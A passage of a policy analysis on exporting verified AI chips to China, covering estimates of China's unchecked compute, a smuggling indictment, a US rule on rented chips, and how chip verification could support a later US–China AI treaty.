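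A smaller training run is much easier to move to unchecked chips. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs about 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month at 40% utilization. DeepSeek reportedly received 16,000 Huawei chips, which would equal about 12,000 H100s if all of them were the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. That is enough in theory, but 40% utilization would be optimistic because DeepSeek struggled to use the chips.

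Growing civilian demand can also cancel the effect, as the last row of the table shows. When civilian work doubles to 160 units, it uses all the verified chips and still needs 80 of the unchecked ones, which leaves the military with its original 20. Chips were so scarce in China in 2026 that the market looked more like this row than the one above it. New H200s would mostly have gone to work that was waiting for chips, so few existing chips would have been freed.

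But a shortage only protects the seller if Beijing lets civilian companies compete for chips on equal terms, and Beijing can put military projects first instead. Chips could also reach the military through the market, because many of the firms that win Chinese military AI contracts are civilian companies.

### How large is the unchecked stock?

Phillips-Robins and Tan say an estimate of China's compute has to include the chips already installed, domestic production, lawful imports, smuggling and how long each kind of chip lasts. Older imports still matter, since DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before Washington tightened its controls in 2023.

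Estimates by several organizations can be combined into a rough total for late 2026:

| Part of the stock | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and lawful imports, end of 2025 | 1 million | Not available |
| Smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chinese production in 2026 | 390,000 | 230,000 to 870,000 |
| H200s sold in 2026 without known on-chip checks | 100,000 | 80,000 to 130,000 |
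| Total | About 2.2 million | 1.6 to 3.6 million |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI. The central figure for 2026 production is CNAS's forecast, and the low figure is from the estimate IAPS cites. The high figure is based on the assumptions that Huawei repeats its first-half shipments of 572,000 chips and that all of them are 910Cs. The total doesn't include chips smuggled in during 2026 or subtract chips that have worn out.

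The last row results from American policy. If Nvidia and AMD delivered all 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May, the unchecked stock would grow by more than a third.

The table does not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China's total compute does. Subtracting Epoch AI's figures for owned and smuggled chips from that total leaves about 1.1 million rented chips. This estimate is crude because the two organizations may also disagree about the other categories.

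### The dispute over Huawei's production

The Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at 800,000. If all the chips were 910Cs, those estimates would be worth about 150,000 and 610,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The difference is more than four times the size of the cloud company's order.

Analysts can reach such different numbers by counting different things. Each Huawei 910C contains two pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces gives twice the number of finished chips. "Ascend" also covers weaker models, so a total for Ascend chips can include more than 910Cs. Estimates based only on what Chinese factories can make will be lower than those that add the chips Huawei probably obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. High-speed memory adds uncertainty because Huawei can't finish a chip without it, and outsiders don't know how much the company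 has stockpiled.

Later shipment figures suggest that the administration's estimate was too low. Huawei reportedly shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025. In the last quarter of the year it shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents, or about 174,000 chips if all were 910Cs. That makes more than 470,000 chips in three quarters. This total doesn't confirm the figure of 800,000, and some of the chips may have been older models or stock made in 2024.

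### What the Super Micro case adds

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 gives some idea of the scale of smuggling. It names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). The charges against the other two were still unproven at the time.

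The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme in which a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, ordered the servers and claimed they were for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

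Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They give no chip count and do not say that all the servers reached China. At $37,000 per chip, the value in the Russian smuggling case, $510 million would buy about 14,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 68,000. One front company could therefore account for up to a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China. The true number may be lower because some of the servers held B200s, a more expensive Blackwell chip.

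Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

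There were allegedly thousands of replica servers. Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse of them in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker prepared some of the same replicas again. Surveillance cameras recorded them removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on other boxes and servers.

Boxes and labels can easily mislead an inspector who checks nothing else. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically test whether equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering. Even a good inspection only shows whether the listed machines are present. If the owner moves sensitive work to unchecked chips, inspectors have to find working machines that the owner has left off the list.

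### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Few armed forces would want to run secret work on rented chips in a foreign company's data center. Rented chips therefore have much the same effect as verified ones in the arithmetic above. Civilian work moves to them, which leaves more unchecked chips at home for the military.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will give Chinese companies more compute than the limit of about 750 H200s. The bureau decides applications case by case. A data center that was already serving such companies must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future chip purchases.

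The limit applies to a single data center or to linked ones that work as a shared pool (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so a Chinese customer can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings. The customer might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be adequate for serving users but poor for one large training run. At 40% utilization, 750 H200s would take more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

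BIS also tried to prevent the use of intermediaries, so the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. If a data center cannot or will not say who owns and controls its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

The exception for recommendation systems, which rank products, videos or other content for users, leaves room for segregation, although BIS reasons that these systems pose less of a security threat. A company such as ByteDance could run its recommendation systems on chips abroad and free an equal amount of compute in China for other work. The foreign chips would have to run only recommendation systems, and someone would have to file a report with BIS, but neither condition limits what the company does with the chips it frees in China.

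Overall, the rule probably makes segregation harder. If a Chinese company loses 10,000 rented chips and moves the work home, that work occupies chips that the military might have used. Verified chips also become more valuable to the company because it has lost one of its alternatives. The effect depends on enforcement, and in December 2026 the 90-day period had not ended.

### Declaring large data centers

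A seller could ask China to declare the location and power supply of every data center above a certain size. This would make it hard to hide a cluster big enough for the largest training runs. At the server power used earlier, 320,000 H200s need about 400 MW, and less efficient Huawei chips would need more. Satellites could probably spot an undeclared site of that size.

If China had to declare only data centers above 10 MW, an undeclared site could still power about 8,000 H200s, enough to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over a month. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW would reduce that to 800 chips, which would need about a year, but China would have to declare many more sites. Even a complete list would not show what the data centers were computing.

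Declarations would add little work for the cloud company, which has already given its address. They would be a much bigger concession for Beijing, because a complete list would include military sites. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's government has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But Malaysia would be collecting this information for itself, which is a smaller concession than giving it to a rival.

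### Counting the chips already in China

A census would go further by recording how many chips each owner has. Sales records would help count lawful imports, but even those records are incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records of licenses and exports show cumulative shipments, not current inventories. Existing recordkeeping rules generally don't require owners to keep inventory logs. BIS did require them from foreign data centers in its validated end-user program, but the November rule abolished that program.

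Smuggled chips would be harder to count because their owners would have to admit to having them. An amnesty could help, but it would reward the buyers. To count Chinese-made chips, inspectors would need Huawei to open its production and sales records, and they would need a way to recognize a genuine Huawei chip without relying only on Huawei's word.

The census results would also go out of date quickly. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped about 95,000 AI chips a month, nearly as many as the whole H200 order, so a census would need continuous reports from the factories. It would tell the seller more about the unchecked stock than any of the other remedies, but it would also burden the buyer the most, because every large chip owner in China would have to take part so that one company could buy 100,000 chips.

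A smaller version would be a trade-in, in which the buyer scraps an equivalent unchecked chip, or places it under inspection, for each verified chip it receives. In the example, the country would give up 80 of its 100 unchecked units, and the military would stay at 20. The cloud company would have to give up about 132,000 Huawei 910Cs for its 100,000 H200s. It probably doesn't own that many, and a company short of chips would gain almost nothing by trading.

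### Limits on total compute

Limits tied to China's total compute address segregation more directly, because they don't depend on which chip does which job. The seller assumes that every verified chip will free an unchecked one for sensitive work, then decides whether that is acceptable. For the order of 100,000, that would mean up to 100,000 more H100-equivalents for the Chinese military.

Under this approach the buyer faces no extra inspections but may get fewer chips. The seller must estimate the unchecked stock, and the estimate is poor, with a range of 1.6 to 3.6 million. The seller could offer a larger quota in return for a declaration or a partial census, either of which could narrow the range. China could decide whether the extra chips were worth the disclosure.

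### Intelligence monitoring

Satellites, procurement records, intercepted messages and human sources could show whether military work was growing on unchecked chips. They don't depend on the buyer's cooperation, and they cover smuggled and Chinese-made chips as well as verified ones. They are more useful for finding a large new data center than for working out what an existing one is used for.

If the agencies found that China had moved civilian work to the H200s and given its old chips to the military, the seller would have no violation to punish. It could stop selling anyway, but the cloud company would then lose its supply after following every rule. A contract could allow the seller to slow deliveries if China's military compute passed a certain level. The company's supply would then depend on decisions by an army it doesn't control, and Washington might refuse to show it the evidence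 for a slowdown.

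## Would verified chips in China make a later treaty easier?

Verified chips in China would probably make a later treaty somewhat easier, mainly because both governments would learn how well the checks work. The chips themselves would matter less, because they would soon be a tiny part of the compute the treaty had to cover unless the sales continued or China's own chips began to carry similar checks.

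Under the later treaty, the United States and China would both limit some kind of AI development, such as very large training runs, and each would check that the other was complying.

### The case for starting early

If governments began work on on-chip metering only after signing a treaty, it would take five and a half to eight years to reach enough chips, by the estimate Ansari cites. Suppose a serious AI accident in 2030 persuaded both countries to limit large training runs. If the Chinese cloud company's 100,000 chips already contained verification hardware, inspectors could start checking them immediately instead of waiting for the company to replace them.

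The company's engineers would also have had years of practice at keeping the chips reporting through repairs, network failures and firmware updates. Inspectors would know how many chips fail to reply on a typical day when nobody is cheating, and both governments would want that figure before one accused the other of breaking a treaty. If the rate were 0.1%, for example, 100 of the 100,000 chips would fail to reply each day.

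Almost nobody has this kind of experience. Ansari reviews the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that the Trump administration later revoked, and Britain's voluntary testing program. None of them created an independent technical way to confirm how much compute a developer used for training.

In their IAPS study of near-term verification methods, Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a chance to test methods that could later support broader AI agreements. The tests would be useful even without a treaty, because they would improve enforcement in the meantime. The argument is convincing for location checks, since a treaty would also have to keep track of chips. It is less convincing for limits on training, because Avellar and Grunewald rate none of the near-term checks on chip use as highly effective.

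Much of this testing doesn't require selling anything to China. Location checks in Malaysia would also reveal error rates, and would keep some chips from disappearing into places where treaty inspectors could not find them. But Malaysia can't provide a test against a powerful state that owns the chips.

Selling chips to China might be a poor test of the verification. It would reveal ordinary faults, but a Chinese laboratory that found a way to fake the reports would have good reason to keep it secret until it mattered. Aarne and Petrie propose giving randomly chosen devices to security researchers to attack. These researchers are more likely to report a flaw because they build their reputations on publishing them.

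### The case for keeping chips concentrated

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that concentrating AI chips, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must join a treaty. They list concentrating and tracking existing chips among the tasks governments need to start early. They also suggest that strong export controls and very secure model weights might make a treaty unnecessary, "at least in the short term", because the United States could control frontier AI through its own laws.

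The concentration of advanced chips in a few countries may not last, because China makes its own. Refusing to sell gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips would carry no checks that the United States had helped design. China also already has so much compute that a serious treaty would have to include it. Concentration is therefore a better argument against spreading chips across dozens of new countries than against selling 100,000 to one declared site in China, since that sale would give inspectors more chips to count but would not add a government to the negotiations.

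Distrust could be a bigger problem. Chinese officials questioned the H20 because of American talk of location tracking, and they might see a treaty that used the same hardware as an extension of US export controls. If Washington had ever used the checks to gain an advantage in a trade dispute, the hardware would make a treaty harder to reach.

Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of FlexHEG to be improvised for particular chips, possibly without any attempt to win international trust. They think worries about hidden attacks would eventually make such a system unacceptable for a treaty. But they expect a new international body to begin with an imperfect standard based on existing technology. The exported chips could meet that standard while engineers from both countries designed a better one.

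### How much would the chips cover?

A treaty's coverage is the share of a country's compute that carries working checks:

coverage = verified chips ÷ (verified chips + unverified chips)

If China had 100,000 verified H200s and unverified chips equivalent to 1 million H200s, verification would cover about 9% of the total (100,000 ÷ 1,100,000). If the unverified chips were equivalent to 2.2 million H200s, the central estimate for late 2026, it would cover about 4%.

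Coverage changes as new chips arrive and old ones wear out or become obsolete. The table starts from the 9% case and leaves out smuggling. It assumes that a fifth of all chips are retired each year and that China adds 400,000 H100-equivalents of its own each year, close to CNAS's forecast for 2026.

| What happens after the first sale | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
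| No more verified chips | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Another 100,000 verified chips every year | 9% | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| The same yearly sales, and all new Chinese-made chips carry checks | 9% | 42% | 71% | 84% |

With steady sales, coverage slowly approaches the verified share of new chips. In the middle row, 100,000 of the 500,000 new chips each year are verified, so coverage would never exceed 20%. If Chinese production grew by 50% a year instead of staying flat, yearly sales of 100,000 would leave coverage below 8% after five years. Huawei's reported first-half shipments nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, so 50% growth is not an extreme assumption.

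A treaty would therefore depend much more on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's exports. Selling verified chips might help indirectly if Chinese engineers learned enough from them to build similar checks into their own. Governments could also add verification devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to those chips. If they are right, starting with verified imports would save less time.

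High coverage can still leave a dangerous number of chips unchecked. In the bottom row's scenario, about 328,000 unverified H100-equivalents would remain after five years. An owner who could link them all could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 90 days. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, so that inspectors would know where the older chips are.

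### Turning export checks into treaty checks

At least four features of the verification system would have to change before it could support a treaty. It would no longer serve just the seller, but would have to satisfy two governments that both have secrets to protect.

| Feature | One-sided export check | Treaty check |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Nvidia and BIS | Both governments or an international body |
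| Who holds the keys | Nvidia or a US agency | Several parties, none of which can act alone |
| Which rules the chips check | Location and US limits on use | Limits that both countries have accepted |
| Who settles disputes | BIS, which can stop sales | A body that neither country controls |

The easiest change would be to who receives the data. The chips could send the same signed reports to a different server, and a contract could require the switch once a treaty took effect. The auditors would have to change too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors for export checks, but China would be unlikely to accept a treaty inspector accredited by the US Commerce Department.

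The keys could be much harder to change. Ansari explains that in Petrie's design for operating licenses, the chip checks signatures using public keys that are permanently written into its memory at the factory. A chip built with only an American key could never accept licenses signed by an international body. The manufacturer would need to include extra keys when it made the chip, before anyone knew who would belong to the treaty.

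Sharing the keys also creates new ways to cheat. If both countries approve stricter firmware but each can still extend the old version, one could install the new firmware in its declared data centers while secretly extending the old firmware elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several signatures for an extension, or keeping each signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, though they leave the details of the numbering system to further research. Chips could also report which firmware they were running, but a government could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit.

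The rules would need regular updates. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and a limit set in the original sales contract would be badly out of date.

China might insist that the seller could only loosen the rules on chips China had already bought. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, and it would reassure a buyer who feared new restrictions after delivery. But a treaty might need to add restrictions, and the ratchet would prevent that. A compromise would allow a new restriction only if China signed it too.

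The chips would also have been made without the factory oversight that Aarne and Petrie want for a treaty, which includes independent testing of every security processor. Inspectors could later take apart a sample of the cloud company's chips, but they could no longer observe their manufacture.

Dispute settlement would probably be the last part of a treaty to be worked out. If 300 chips stopped responding under an export deal, BIS could hold back the next shipment while it investigated. Under a treaty between equals, neither country would be the other's supplier, so they would need an agreed deadline for an explanation, a right to inspect, and a list of penalties milder than ending the treaty.

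### When would both countries keep their promises?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to work out when countries would keep to an agreement. In the model, two rival powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each can comply or secretly cheat. If one discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the limits too, and they race.

Compliance by both is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. The race might also end in a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI systems, which is worth 0 to both. The country that cheats first can therefore expect:

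value of cheating = *W* × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins

The agreement is stable if this comes to less than 1 for both countries. Aarne and Petrie use *W* = 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe as an example. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough.

Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise between governments that mainly want to keep what they have and those that would value every gain in territory and resources. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure than the survey's because they are considering a world without international cooperation.

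In the model, cheating is never worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is high enough, even for a country that is sure to win. Under the inequality, that threshold is 1 − 1 ÷ *W*, or 33% when *W* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give it as 1 ÷ *W*, which is correct only when *W* is 2.

Verification makes an agreement more stable by reducing the first cheater's chance of winning. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, neither side gets much of a lead and the cheater's chance stays near 50%. Unverified chips increase that chance. If a million of them raised it to 85%, cheating would be worth about 1.15 in the original example, and the agreement would be unstable.

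Chips that enforce the rules prevent some cheating, but a country that found a way around the enforcement could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Chips that only report violations avoid this problem, but they would leave both countries with a large amount of unrestricted compute, so a very fast race could begin if the agreement collapsed.

The model also applies to the decision to join a treaty. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race, staying out would be worth 1.08, and it would refuse to join unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. If selling chips to China cut the American chance to 70%, staying out would be worth 0.95. The sale would therefore make a treaty more attractive to Washington by weakening its position, and Washington is unlikely to welcome that argument. An order of 100,000 chips would also barely affect the odds. Aarne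 and Petrie suggest that the country behind in the race could offer other concessions.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, a 68% chance of winning, rather than 74%, would be enough to justify cheating. The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, but real violations range from one refused inspection to a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge both simplifications, and add that a country with a huge lead could slow down to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

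### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first discussion of AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from China's state broadcaster (央视新闻). Trump and Xi announced the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit soon afterward. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

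Both governments described an agenda about AI risks. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up direct alerts about serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had also mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

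The Chinese list was similar. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), describes three areas for progress: defining and grading serious risks, deciding which incidents to report and how fast, and giving more countries a voice. It also calls for consequences when a government fails to report an incident. None of these lists includes chip sales or chip verification.

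Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

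*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave 27 November as the date of the next round of US-China AI talks. Neither side is known to have announced a result.

Chips remained a separate dispute. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, and that his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access. Bessent was therefore involved in both the AI dialogue and chip policy, and could have connected them.

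The incident channel could still give the two governments some practice sharing sensitive technical information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A treaty on compute would need similar arrangements for missing chips and suspicious training runs.

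Such a treaty looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If a treaty were ten years away and a fifth of the remaining chips were retired each year, only about 11,000 of the cloud company's 100,000 chips would still be running when it began.
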